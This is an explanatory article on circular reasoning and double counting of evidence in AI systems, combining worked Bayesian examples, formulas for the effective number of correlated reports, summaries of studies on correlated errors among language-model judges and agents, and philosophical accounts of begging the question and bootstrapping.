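# Detecting circular reasoning and double counting of evidence in AI systems

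## What are circular reasoning and double counting, and when are they errors?

Circular reasoning supports a claim with reasons that depend on that claim. Double counting gives one piece of evidence the weight of several because it appears in several places. Both leave a reasoner more confident than the evidence justifies. Logicians, historians, intelligence analysts and engineers who combine sensor readings have had to deal with them, often under other names.

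Circular reasoning and double counting matter in modern AI systems because these systems usually draw on several inputs, such as documents they search for, notes they stored earlier and messages from other models. Any of these inputs can repeat a fact the system already has, and some can repeat the system's own earlier conclusion.

### The basic terms

Suppose an AI assistant has to judge whether a river road is flooded after a night of rain. A driver saw water across the road and posted about it. A local news site rewrote the post as a short item, and a traffic app copied the item into its list of warnings. The assistant finds the post, the news item and the app's warning.

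The assistant's *inference chain* is the series of steps from its inputs to "the road is under water", including retrieval, memory and messages from other models. A *report* is any item offered as support for the claim, so the assistant has three. An *evidence root* is the original observation or study from which reports descend. All three reports here have the same root, the driver's look at the water. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a study of evidence in groups of AI agents, uses "evidence root" in this sense. Each of its simulated worlds contains four independent roots, and the experiment varies whether a set of four reports draws on shared or separate roots. It also varies the style of the reports, since two reports can look alike but have different roots, or look different but share one.

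The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a report should move the assistant. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If drivers are four times as likely to post such a message when the road is under water as when it is dry, the ratio is 4. The ratio gives only the size of the move, so the assistant also needs a starting point, the prior probability. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) separate the evidence from the starting point when they try to estimate how probable it is that various systems are conscious. They start every system at a prior of one in six, and they trust the direction and size of the evidence more than the final probabilities.

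Say that a night of rain floods the road one time in five. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and the rule for updating them is a multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

One post with a ratio of 4 raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. This is the *posterior*, the probability of the claim after taking the evidence into account. Using *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the prior is −2 and the post adds 2, giving 0, which means even odds. Double counting adds the same term to this sum twice.

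Adding the terms is correct only under *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is known, one report doesn't help predict another. Two drivers who reach the water from opposite ends and never speak come close to meeting this condition. Their posts will usually agree because both respond to the same river. Together they bring the sum to +2, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. The news item and the app entry fail the condition badly, because if the driver mistook a large puddle for a flood, both repeat the mistake. An assistant that still adds +2 for each of the three reports reaches 94 percent, when the evidence supports only 50 percent.

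Reports can also fail to be conditionally independent without sharing an evidence root. Two water gauges on the same faulty power supply will go wrong together, though each takes its own measurement. Double counting therefore means giving reports that share an evidence root or a source of error the weight that independent reports would deserve. Conditional independence is an assumption about the world, and careful modellers state it, as Shiller and colleagues do when they list their model's assumptions.

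*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated assistant gives an 80 percent chance that the road is under water, the road is under water about 80 times in 100. The assistant that counts both the news site and the app will give 94 percent on mornings when the true rate is 50 percent. This error can be detected only over many mornings, because a flood on any one morning is consistent with either figure.

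### Two shapes in a graph

Circular reasoning and double counting both have simple shapes in a diagram with a point, or node, for every observation, report and conclusion. An arrow runs from one node to another whenever the second derives from the first, and a path is any route that follows the arrows.

*Circular support* occurs when a path leads back to its start. The assistant concludes that the road is under water, writes this in a memory note, and later cites the note as a reason for the conclusion. Double counting occurs when one root reaches the conclusion by several paths. The driver's observation reaches the assistant directly, through the news site, and through the app, which got it from the news site.

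*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) defines a directed acyclic graph as one in which no path starts and ends at the same node. ("Data incest" is the term for double counting in that line of research.) The driver's graph is acyclic but still produces double counting, so a program that searches only for cycles would miss the error.

*Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) has a compact example with five nodes. Nodes 3 and 4 have each already absorbed the estimates of nodes 1 and 2, and node 5 then hears from both 3 and 4. Write $e_1$ to $e_4$ for the log-odds that each node's own evidence contributes. Node 3 passes on $e_1+e_2+e_3$, node 4 passes on $e_1+e_2+e_4$, and a node that simply adds the two gets

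$$2e_1 + 2e_2 + e_3 + e_4.$$

Node 5 counts the evidence from nodes 1 and 2 twice because two paths lead to it from each of them. To correct the total, node 5 has to subtract one copy of each node's evidence, so it needs a record of what nodes 1 and 2 contributed.

The loop and the fork no longer look like different mistakes once the graph includes time. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives each agent a new node at each time step. With $S$ agents, agent $s$ at time $k$ becomes node $n = s + S(k-1)$, so with two agents, agent 1 is node 1, then node 3, then node 5. Because information travels only forward in time, no path can return to its starting node, and the graph therefore has no loops.

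Double counting can occur when information reaches an agent by several paths from the same origin. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes an agent 1 that tells agent 2 its opinion, remembers that opinion, and then hears it back from agent 2 as if it were new. Two distinct paths connect agent 1 at time 1 with agent 1 at time 3, so agent 1's original information counts twice. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) follows two agents for longer, to a seventh node, where an uncorrected sum would include the estimate from node 1 three times.

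The assistant's memory note behaves in the same way. After the driver's post, its log-odds stand at 0. If it treats its stored note as a new report worth +2 at each later check, the log-odds rise to 2, then 4, then 6, although nobody has looked at the river again. Circular reasoning and double counting belong together because a loop counts the same evidence once per round. The practical difference is that a fork adds a fixed number of extra counts, while a loop keeps adding them for as long as it runs. A loop can also start without evidence, since later rounds will amplify a guess if that is what the first note recorded.

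### The newspaper, the rumour and the rehearsed argument

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) illustrates the error with a person who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by picturing a page of the timetable from memory. Wittgenstein argues that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time unless the memory of the page can itself be tested. He compares relying on an untested memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, commentators disagree about the surrounding argument, even about its intended conclusion, but the newspaper comparison doesn't depend on that argument.

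In the graph, the newspaper example is a fork, in which one edition reaches one reader through several copies. An extra copy would reveal a smudge or a missing page in the first, but it has no bearing on whether the reporter got the story right, which is what the reader wanted to know.

Some language models count copies of the same report as additional evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or several identical reports attributed to different outlets. The model phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims when given one report and 90 percent when given three identical ones.

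Journalists and intelligence analysts call a wider form of the problem circular reporting, in which information seems to come from independent sources but comes from one. In another example of a fork, forged documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger reached several governments through different agencies before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An American intelligence official later told the Los Angeles Times that it was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

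Circular reporting also produces true loops. Alex Haley, the author of *Roots*, told a group of Gambian experts his family's story of an ancestor named Kunta Kinte and asked for an oral historian who might confirm it. A man in the village of Juffure then told him a very similar story. The man's story later turned out to be a retelling of what Haley had told the experts. Another loop began in 2007, when a Wikipedia editor wrote in the article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010 and came back in 2015 with a supporting source from 2011. The linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

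When information is passed along, the agreement between accounts tends to stay visible while their shared basis gets lost. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) raises this concern about AI agents that read and summarise a shared feed. Agents may offer different explanations that all rest on the same unverified connection, and after a few rounds of summary an inference can circulate as a verified finding. In the paper's experiments, most rumours survived a majority vote and also review by a judge with access to the original material.

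A person can make the same error without copies or other speakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described how in his essay "One Argument Against an Army" (15 August 2007). According to the summary relayed by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] One Argument Against An Army*, the mistake is to weigh each counterargument separately against all the supporting arguments. No single counterargument can outweigh them all, so the believer rejects each one and grows more certain each time.

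In Yudkowsky's story, the country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of sending meteors down on its cities. There are three clues: the meteors fell near the border, the Sylvanian stock market moved beforehand, and the ambassador muttered about vengeance from heaven. Objections then arrive one at a time, such as that Sylvania trades heavily with Freedonia and that it has no space programme. If each clue adds 1 to the log-odds of guilt and each objection subtracts 1, the clues bring the total to +3 and four objections lower it to −1, which favours innocence. A citizen who counts all three clues again at every objection adds a net 2 each time and finishes at +11.

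She counts each clue once in the belief she already held and again each time she rehearses it. Recalling the clues is harmless in itself. She would get the right answer if she also recalled the earlier objections and recalculated her belief from the start.

### Cases that look similar and are harmless

A detector that flagged every repeated source and every loop would raise a great many false alarms.

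One observation can be evidence on two different questions. The driver's post bears on whether the road is under water and on whether the driver will be late for work, and it should count fully toward both answers. This becomes an error only if someone later uses the two answers as separate grounds for a third claim, such as that traffic is bad across the whole district. Shiller and colleagues put the same data about a system into 13 models, each for a different stance on what counts as evidence of consciousness, and then take a weighted average of the results. Averaging is safe here because if all 13 models give 60 percent, the average is also 60 percent. Multiplying the 13 likelihood ratios could have counted a single fact about the system up to 13 times.

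Many sound calculations repeat in a loop until the answer stops changing. Suppose a firm pays its manager a bonus of 10 percent of the profit that remains after the bonus, and the profit before the bonus is 110. The bonus depends on the remaining profit, which depends on the bonus. If the first guess is 0, the successive answers are 11, 9.9, 10.01 and 9.999, which approach 10. If the first guess is 50, the answers are 6, 10.4 and 9.96, which also approach 10. The result does not depend on the first guess, whereas in the memory-note loop it depends on how many times the assistant repeated the loop. But settling on an answer does not show that every kind of loop is sound. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* notes that data incest also arises in belief propagation, a widely used method in which the nodes of a network repeatedly exchange probabilities. Those probabilities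 can stop changing even when some evidence has been counted twice.

Beliefs can also support one another without circularity if there is outside evidence for them. "The river is high" makes "the road is under water" more probable, and vice versa. If a gauge upstream supports the first and the driver's post supports the second, each belief properly gains from the other's evidence. The error is to let the gauge reading raise confidence that the road is flooded, and then count that added confidence as new evidence that the river is high. Without the gauge and the post, the two beliefs would still fit together, but there would be no reason to believe either.

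Finally, reports that depend on each other can still add something. A news site that telephones the council before it reprints the driver's message has brought in a new root. Repeated readings from one instrument are the commonest example. Say a thermometer has a fixed offset of unknown size, typically about 1 degree, and each reading also scatters by about 1 degree around that offset. Averaging $n$ readings shrinks the scatter and leaves the offset alone, so the typical error is

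$$\sqrt{1 + 1/n}\ \text{degrees}.$$

One reading is off by about 1.4 degrees, and the average of four is off by about 1.1. Someone who treated the four readings as independent would calculate an error of 0.7 degrees for the average. Averaging more readings can't bring the error below 1 degree.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) makes this distinction in one of the prompts it tests. The prompt states that a copy or rewording adds no information, but that the value of several original reports from one source depends on the process that produced them, so the model should avoid both undercounting and overcounting them. A *count-once rule*, which gives each source or root the weight of one report, is right for the three flood warnings, but for the thermometer it discards three readings that would have improved the estimate.

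## How much do they inflate confidence?

### Copies

Suppose an assistant is checking whether a pharmacy will be open on a public holiday, and it starts with even odds. It finds a directory whose holiday listings are right 70 percent of the time, both for shops that open and for shops that close. The directory lists the pharmacy as open, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the posterior probability that the pharmacy will be open is 0.70.

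A second site copies the listing, and the assistant takes the copy for an independent check. It multiplies by 2.33 again, which gives odds of 5.44 to 1 and a posterior of 0.845. In general, counting a report $n$ times when it is right with probability $r$ moves even odds to

$$\frac{r^n}{r^n+(1-r)^n}.$$

In the pharmacy example, counting the directory three times gives a confidence of 0.927, four times gives 0.967, and five times gives 0.986. The directory is no more reliable than before, so the door will still be locked on three visits in ten, whereas a confidence of 98.6 percent implies about one visit in 70.

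The 0.845 figure would be correct if the second site had called the pharmacy itself and were just as reliable. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara uses the same two numbers, 0.700 for a copy and 0.845 for an independent second report, to prove that no rule based only on the reports can be correct in both cases.

Counting the same listing more than once can make an assistant's answer less accurate than if it had never found the directory. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the pharmacy is open and 0 if it is closed. Lower is better. The expected score is 0.210 if the assistant counts the listing once, 0.231 if it counts it twice, and 0.262 if it counts it three times. An assistant that looked nothing up and always answered "50 percent" would score 0.250. Counting three times scores worse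 than that because it produces a stated probability of 0.927, which is further from the true rate of 0.70 than 0.50 is.

Double counting can inflate confidence in unlikely claims even more. If only one pharmacy in a hundred opens on the holiday, the listing should raise the probability that the pharmacy is open from 1 percent to 2.3 percent. Counting the listing five times raises it to 41 percent.

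### Loops

A loop can inflate confidence in the same way even when only part of a conclusion comes back. Imagine that the assistant publishes its answer on a page that its own later searches find, and that it gives such pages less than full weight. Let $e$ be the log-odds from the original listing, and let $g$ be the fraction of the current log-odds that returns each round as if it were new evidence. If the assistant recalculates its total $L$ each round from the listing and the returned part, then

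$$L_{\text{next}} = e + gL.$$

Starting from $e$, the total grows as $e(1+g+g^2+\dots)$. For any $g$ below 1 it settles at

$$L = \frac{e}{1-g}.$$

With $g=0.5$, the listing ends up with twice its proper weight, which gives a confidence of 0.845, the same as with a single undetected copy. With $g=0.8$, it gets five times its proper weight, and confidence rises to 0.986. In a real system $g$ would vary from round to round, but this simple illustration shows how sensitive the result is to $g$ when most of a conclusion returns. The multiplier is 10 at $g=0.9$ and 20 at $g=0.95$. At $g=1$, the total rises by $e$ every round without limit, as with the memory note about the flooded road.

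A loop with $g$ below 1 may be harder to notice because the confidence levels off, so a check that looks only for runaway confidence would miss it. After ten rounds at $g=0.8$, the assistant's confidence has reached 0.980, and later rounds barely change it.

In the same equation, a guess with no evidence behind it fades when $g$ is below 1 if it enters only once, as the starting value of $L$. At $g=0.8$, about 11 percent of it remains after ten rounds. If the assistant instead stores the guess among its inputs and adds it again every round, the guess takes the place of $e$ and ends up multiplied by the same $1/(1-g)$.

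### Reports that are partly dependent

Many related reports are only partly independent. For example, two directories might start from the same official register and then each telephone some of the shops. Statisticians measure the combined value of such reports with the *effective number of reports*, the number of independent reports that would carry the same information.

The calculation is easiest for numerical estimates. Suppose $k$ reports estimate the same quantity and each has an error with variance $v$, the average squared size of the error when errors average zero. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two reports, so that $\rho=0$ means uncorrelated errors and $\rho=1$ means identical ones. The variance of their average includes $k$ terms for the individual errors and $k(k-1)$ terms for pairs of errors:

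$$\frac{kv+k(k-1)\rho v}{k^2}=\frac{v\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}.$$

The average of $m$ independent reports has variance $v/m$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 2 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
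| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more such reports can never raise the total above 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reports are equivalent to only about nine independent ones.

The formula goes back to Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965). Survey researchers needed it because people who live close together tend to give similar answers, so a hundred interviews on one street give less information than a hundred across a country. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the same problem for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and finds that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably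 low". Dependence isn't always as even as a single $\rho$ suggests. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is equivalent to the same number of independent experts or fewer, but that in some cases theory gives only a range for that number.

When the errors are normal and the question is whether a claim is true, the average log-odds of the reports should also be multiplied by the effective number. This agrees at the extremes with *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), in which having $N$ independent experts multiplies one expert's accuracy measure by $N$, and perfectly correlated experts add nothing to the first. Starting from even odds, ten such reports that each support 70 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, should together raise the probability to about 82 percent. Treating them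 as independent raises it to 99.98 percent.

For yes-or-no reports, the formula is an approximation and can overstate how much the reports are worth. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives an exact calculation for a source that forms its own view and then issues several reports, each of which may garble that view. When each report is right 70 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.3, a second agreeing report adds 0.516 of an independent report and a third adds 0.158. Together the three are worth 1.67 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At a correlation of 0.6, the second and third add only 0.237 and 0.028.

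The ceiling differs by much more. In the case with correlation 0.3, the source's own view is right 81 percent of the time. A long run of agreeing reports can establish what that view is but can't make it more reliable, so a posterior that starts from even odds can't rise above 81 percent. That is equivalent to about 1.7 independent reports, whereas the formula's ceiling is 3.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors are correlated between language models that act as judges. Nine models from seven model families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by the formula the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five of the judges already provided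 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6.

The models' unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they looked. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of similar individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed, to account for some pairs being hard for everyone. This shared difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5 percent with a finer grouping. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact correlation may not hold for newer ones.

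### One source, many readers

The correlation between reports depends partly on where their errors arise. Bara separates two places in a *shared-root model*. The source differs from the truth by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reader of the source adds a reading error with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, the average of $m$ readings has error variance

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\nu^2}{m}.$$

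More reports reduce the reading error but not the source's error, just as more thermometer readings reduce the scatter but not the offset. The correlation between two reports is the source's share of the total variance, $\rho=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$. The thermometer's two errors are both about 1 degree, so $\rho=0.5$, and any number of its readings is worth less than two independent measurements.

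The value of another reading thus depends on which error is larger. Rereading can help a lot when a document is reliable but hard to read, but it adds almost nothing when the document is easy to read but unreliable, because $\rho$ is then close to 1. If every report comes from a new source, the error variance is $(\sigma^2+\nu^2)/m$, which falls towards zero as $m$ grows.

The readers may also make the same mistakes. This is likely when several AI agents run on one underlying model, because they may all misunderstand a sentence in the same way. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between their reading errors. Then the error variance of the average becomes

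$$\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2+\frac{(1-\gamma)\nu^2}{m},$$

and even an unlimited number of agents can't reduce it below $\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2$. The shared part of the reading error behaves exactly like an extra error in the source.

Bara checked the basic model with simulated data in which the truth, the source's error and the reading error each had a variance of 1. The test measured *coverage*, which is how often a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time actually does. Coverage stayed at about 95 percent when the calculation accounted for the shared source, but fell to 38.1 percent with 32 readings when every reading was treated as independent. With 32 readings, the second method gives an estimated typical error of about 0.24, but the actual figure is about 0.96 because nearly all of the source's error remains.

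### The experiments with language-model agents

The simulation imposed its dependence by design, so Bara also tested a real language model, a small one in Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short synthetic memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one business segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to calculate the total, which the memo never gave.

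This set-up separated the two kinds of error. The total implied by a memo typically differed from the company's true revenue by 50 units, where true revenues averaged 500. The reading error was the model's mistakes in working out that total. Because the companies were fictional, the model couldn't know their revenue from training. When Bara gave it only a company's name, its estimates showed no useful relation to the true figure.

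The first experiment used one memo for each of 300 companies and raised the number of readings from 1 to 32. When the calculation assumed independent readings, coverage of the nominal 95 percent interval fell from 0.940 to 0.263. At 32 readings, the actual error was about 5.5 times what the calculation estimated. A second calculation used the shared-root model, with variances Bara had estimated on 100 other companies, and its coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

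The second experiment tested whether the number of reports was itself a problem by fixing it at 16 and changing how many memos the reports came from. With all 16 from one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the calculation that assumed independence and 0.860 for the one that used the shared root. The gap closed as the number of memos rose, and both calculations reached 0.927 when each report had its own memo. The first calculation's low coverage was therefore due to the shared root rather than the number of reports.

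Coverage under the shared-root calculation was still below 95 percent in the first experiment because the model's reading errors were correlated. If the errors had been independent, averaging 32 readings should have reduced the typical error from about 87 units to 52. It actually fell from 96 to 87. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719 on the separate set of 100 companies. Including this correlation in the calculation brought coverage back to between 94.0 and 95.3 percent for every number of readings.

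That last correction is less secure than the two main results because Bara decided to test it after seeing the simpler calculation fail, though its parameters came entirely from companies outside the test set. If only the memo's own error is counted as shared, the correlation between reports is 0.33 and 32 readings are worth about 2.9 independent reports. The correction also counts the shared reading errors, which raises the correlation to 0.81 and reduces the value of the 32 readings to about 1.2 independent reports.

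All these figures come from one small model with unreliable arithmetic and one kind of synthetic memo. A better model would probably make smaller reading errors, but that would not make it any safer to treat its readings as independent. Once reading errors are negligible, every reading returns the memo's own figure, so 32 readings provide no more evidence than one.

The same pattern appears without any shared document in a much larger set of measurements. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured each error in powers of ten. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around an average, but that average was usually off, like the thermometer with its offset.

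That shared error accounted for a median of 90.6 percent of the variance. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and combining them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered around the right value on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Using different models helped somewhat. The correlation between their answers was 0.591, so thirty answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. The models were fairly small, most under 15 billion parameters, and the data don't show why they err together. Similar training text or features of the questions themselves could produce the pattern.

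Discussion among the agents made their shared error harder to see. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers in two further rounds after reading one another's. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that by the end, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 percent, but the shared error was almost unchanged. Anyone who took the narrower spread as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident in an answer that was almost as wrong as before.

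To correct for dependence with the effective-number formula, a system needs a value for $\rho$. These studies could estimate one because they had the right answers to compare with, but a system working on new questions usually doesn't have them. It can use a value estimated from similar questions with known answers, though the new questions may differ. It can also use a cautious method such as covariance intersection, which combines estimates without needing a value for their correlation but gives wider error ranges.

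## When does an argument rest on its own conclusion, and how can a program tell?

"The bridge is safe, therefore the bridge is safe" is a valid argument, because the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true. But it doesn't help anyone who is unsure whether the bridge is safe. Since the inference is valid, the problem must be in how a person comes to accept the premise.

Philosophers describe this fault with the idea of *transmission*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), an argument transmits justification when a person has reason to believe the conclusion at least partly because she has reason to believe the premise and knows that the conclusion follows from it. Suppose an engineer's inspection gives her a reason to believe that the bridge is safe. She would have that reason without the argument, so the argument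 transmits no justification. A weaker principle, *closure*, still holds here. It requires only that anyone who has reason to believe the premise, and knows what follows from it, also has reason to believe the conclusion, wherever that reason comes from.

### Begging the question

Philosophers traditionally call this fault begging the question, but they disagree about where to look for it. One option is the premises. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, calls an argument circular if a reasoner would have to accept the conclusion as a premise on the way to accepting it. He counts indirect premises as well as direct ones, so a circle can pass through several steps.

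Douglas Walton considers a conversation in which one person has to prove a claim that another doubts. She begs the question if she asks him to grant something he could accept only by accepting the disputed claim, because she has then avoided the work of proving it. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's 1999 paper *Begging the Question*, an argument meant to justify its conclusion begs the question when someone needs a reason independent of the conclusion to believe a premise, and no such reason is available. Roy Sorensen places the fault in the arguer, whose own position becomes less rational, according to Caravello's summary of the view.

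These accounts can disagree about the same words, such as "The minutes are accurate, because a careful secretary wrote them." An auditor who has worked with the secretary elsewhere has a separate reason to think her careful. A new colleague may think so only because the minutes seem accurate. On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, the argument is sound practice when the auditor uses it and circular when the colleague does. A program that reads only the sentence can't tell the two cases apart.

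Walton's account suits a debate, where an argument has to persuade an opponent. A program that combines reports into a conclusion usually has no opponent, so it is more useful to ask, as Sinnott-Armstrong does, whether the premise has support that doesn't depend on the conclusion.

### Moore's hand

The most studied example is G. E. Moore's 1939 attempt to prove that a world exists outside the mind. He held up his hand, said that it was a hand, and concluded that material things exist, since a hand is one. The premise seems true and the conclusion follows, but most readers find the argument unsatisfying.

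*(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle* (Wright, 2002) starts with an inference that works. Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools, so he has absorbed a lethal dose, so he will shortly die. The meal is evidence that he will die because it is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose.

Wright compares this with seeing a man kick a ball between two white posts and inferring that he has scored a goal, and therefore that a game of soccer is taking place. The kick is evidence of a goal only if we already have reason to think a game is taking place. Near a film studio, where a staged scene is as likely as a real match, the kick wouldn't show that there was a goal or a game.

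Suppose the staged scene and the real match look identical, and in a real match a shot like this one counts as a goal 95 percent of the time. After the shot, the probability of a real match is still 50 percent, and the probability of a goal is 47.5 percent. A bystander then says the match is genuine, which raises the probability of a real match to 98 percent and the probability of a goal to 93 percent. The spectator can now infer a match from the goal, but because this shows only that a match is at least as probable as a goal, it sets a minimum of 93 percent, which is below the 98 percent already reached from the bystander's statement.

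Wright calls the general pattern information-dependence. Evidence $e$ supports a claim $p$ only given background information $i$, and part of $i$ follows from $p$. Someone who infers that part of $i$ from $p$ gains no support for it from $e$. Dependence on background information is normal and usually harmless. A boiling kettle shows that the liquid inside is close to 100 degrees only if the liquid is water and the air pressure is near that at sea level. It would be a mistake to infer "this is water at 100 degrees" from the boiling and then use that conclusion as a reason to think the liquid is water.

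Wright argues that Moore made the same error, because an experience of a hand is evidence of a hand only for someone who already has reason to believe in a material world that experience generally reveals. If only experience could support belief in a material world, this diagnosis would imply that every belief about material things rests on an unsupported assumption. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, replies that the diagnosis needn't lead to scepticism if people may rationally rely on such background assumptions. One could defend this by arguing that people have an *entitlement* to these assumptions, a right to accept them without first collecting evidence.

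Pryor (2004), in *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?*, argues instead that Moore's argument does transmit justification, and that its weakness is that it can't persuade a sceptic. On his general view, which he calls dogmatism, an experience of a hand gives an immediate reason to believe that there is a hand. Evidence of a trick would defeat that reason, but nobody has to rule out tricks beforehand. A sceptic who doubts that there is a material world will also distrust the experience. In the terms of *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence*, she has a good reason to believe the conclusion, but her existing doubts prevent her from properly basing a belief on it.

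In 2006 Roger White raised an objection to dogmatism that uses only probability theory. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that a person is a handless brain in a vat that receives the image of a hand. Let $E$ be the experience of seeing a hand, and let $H$ be the claim that the hand is real. Since $V$ predicts $E$, having the experience can't make $V$ less probable. Since $H$ and $V$ can't both be true, it follows that

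$$P(H\mid E)\ \le\ 1-P(V\mid E)\ \le\ 1-P(V).$$

Someone who ends up 99 percent sure that she has a hand must have been at least 99 percent sure before the experience that she wasn't a brain in a vat. The experience can't have made her that sure, because if anything it is evidence that she is one.

White's objection doesn't settle the dispute. It applies to an argument that ends with "I am not a handless brain in a vat", whereas Moore's ended with "there is a material world". The absence of a material world doesn't by itself predict an experience of a hand, so the second inequality has no counterpart in Moore's argument. Several philosophers have also defended dogmatism against White. Annalisa Coliva takes a position between Wright's and Pryor's. She holds that perception requires people to assume that there is a material world, but not to have a justification for the assumption.

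This dispute matters less for ordinary instruments. Wright's sceptical argument assumes that nothing else could support the background belief, and he points out that this is false for soccer matches and elections, where one can ask a bystander. White's inequality applies to any instrument with a known way of failing. If a fuel gauge can stick at "full" while the tank runs down, someone who sees "full" should be no more confident that the tank is full than they were beforehand that the gauge didn't have this fault. A program should therefore record each source's reliability as a premise of any conclusion it draws from that source.

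### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel (2000) and Stewart Cohen (2002) showed what can happen when that premise is missing. In Vogel's example, a driver named Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked its accuracy. She sees that it reads "full" and comes to believe that the tank is full. She combines that belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same on many other days, concludes each time that the gauge was right, and infers that it is reliable.

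This kind of reasoning is called *bootstrapping*. Roxanne never looks in the tank, so her record of perfect agreement compares the gauge with itself. To see how much the comparison is worth, suppose that a good gauge is right 95 percent of the time and a bad one only half the time. If Roxanne had used a dipstick on ten separate days, ten matches would have multiplied the odds that the gauge is good by

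$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{10}\approx 613,$$

taking even odds to 99.8 percent. Her actual ten matches should multiply the odds by 1, because a bad gauge would also match the beliefs she took from it ten times out of ten.

Vogel directed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, whether or not the believer knows it is reliable. If Roxanne's gauge works, reliabilism seems to imply that she has knowledge at every step, including the last. Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before a person has reason to think the source is reliable. That includes Pryor's dogmatism.

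Requiring a reason first also raises a problem, which Cohen (2010) describes for perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. It seems that nobody should trust perception without a reason to think it reliable, but also that nobody could get such a reason without using perception. Cohen argues that the reason can come before any experience. If we suppose that something looks red, we can reasonably conclude, provisionally and under that supposition, that it is red. So even someone who hasn't looked at anything yet has reason to believe that if a thing looks red, it is red.

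Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in general*, argues that bootstrapping is a problem even for theories that require a reason to trust a source before relying on it. Suppose Roxanne knows from a mechanic that her gauge is right either 90 or 99 percent of the time, with even odds between the two, so she is justified in relying on it. If she then counts ten readings as ten successes without checking the tank, she multiplies the odds in favour of the higher accuracy by $(0.99/0.90)^{10}$, or about 2.6, and becomes 72 percent confident that the gauge is right 99 percent of the time. After a hundred unchecked readings, she is more than 99.9 percent confident of this.

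Weisberg's remedy is a principle he calls *No Feedback*. It applies when a reasoner infers intermediate claims from her premises and then uses those claims to reach a conclusion. Suppose her argument works only if it makes the conclusion at least $x$ probable. Under this principle, the argument fails if the premises don't make the conclusion that probable without the intermediate claims.

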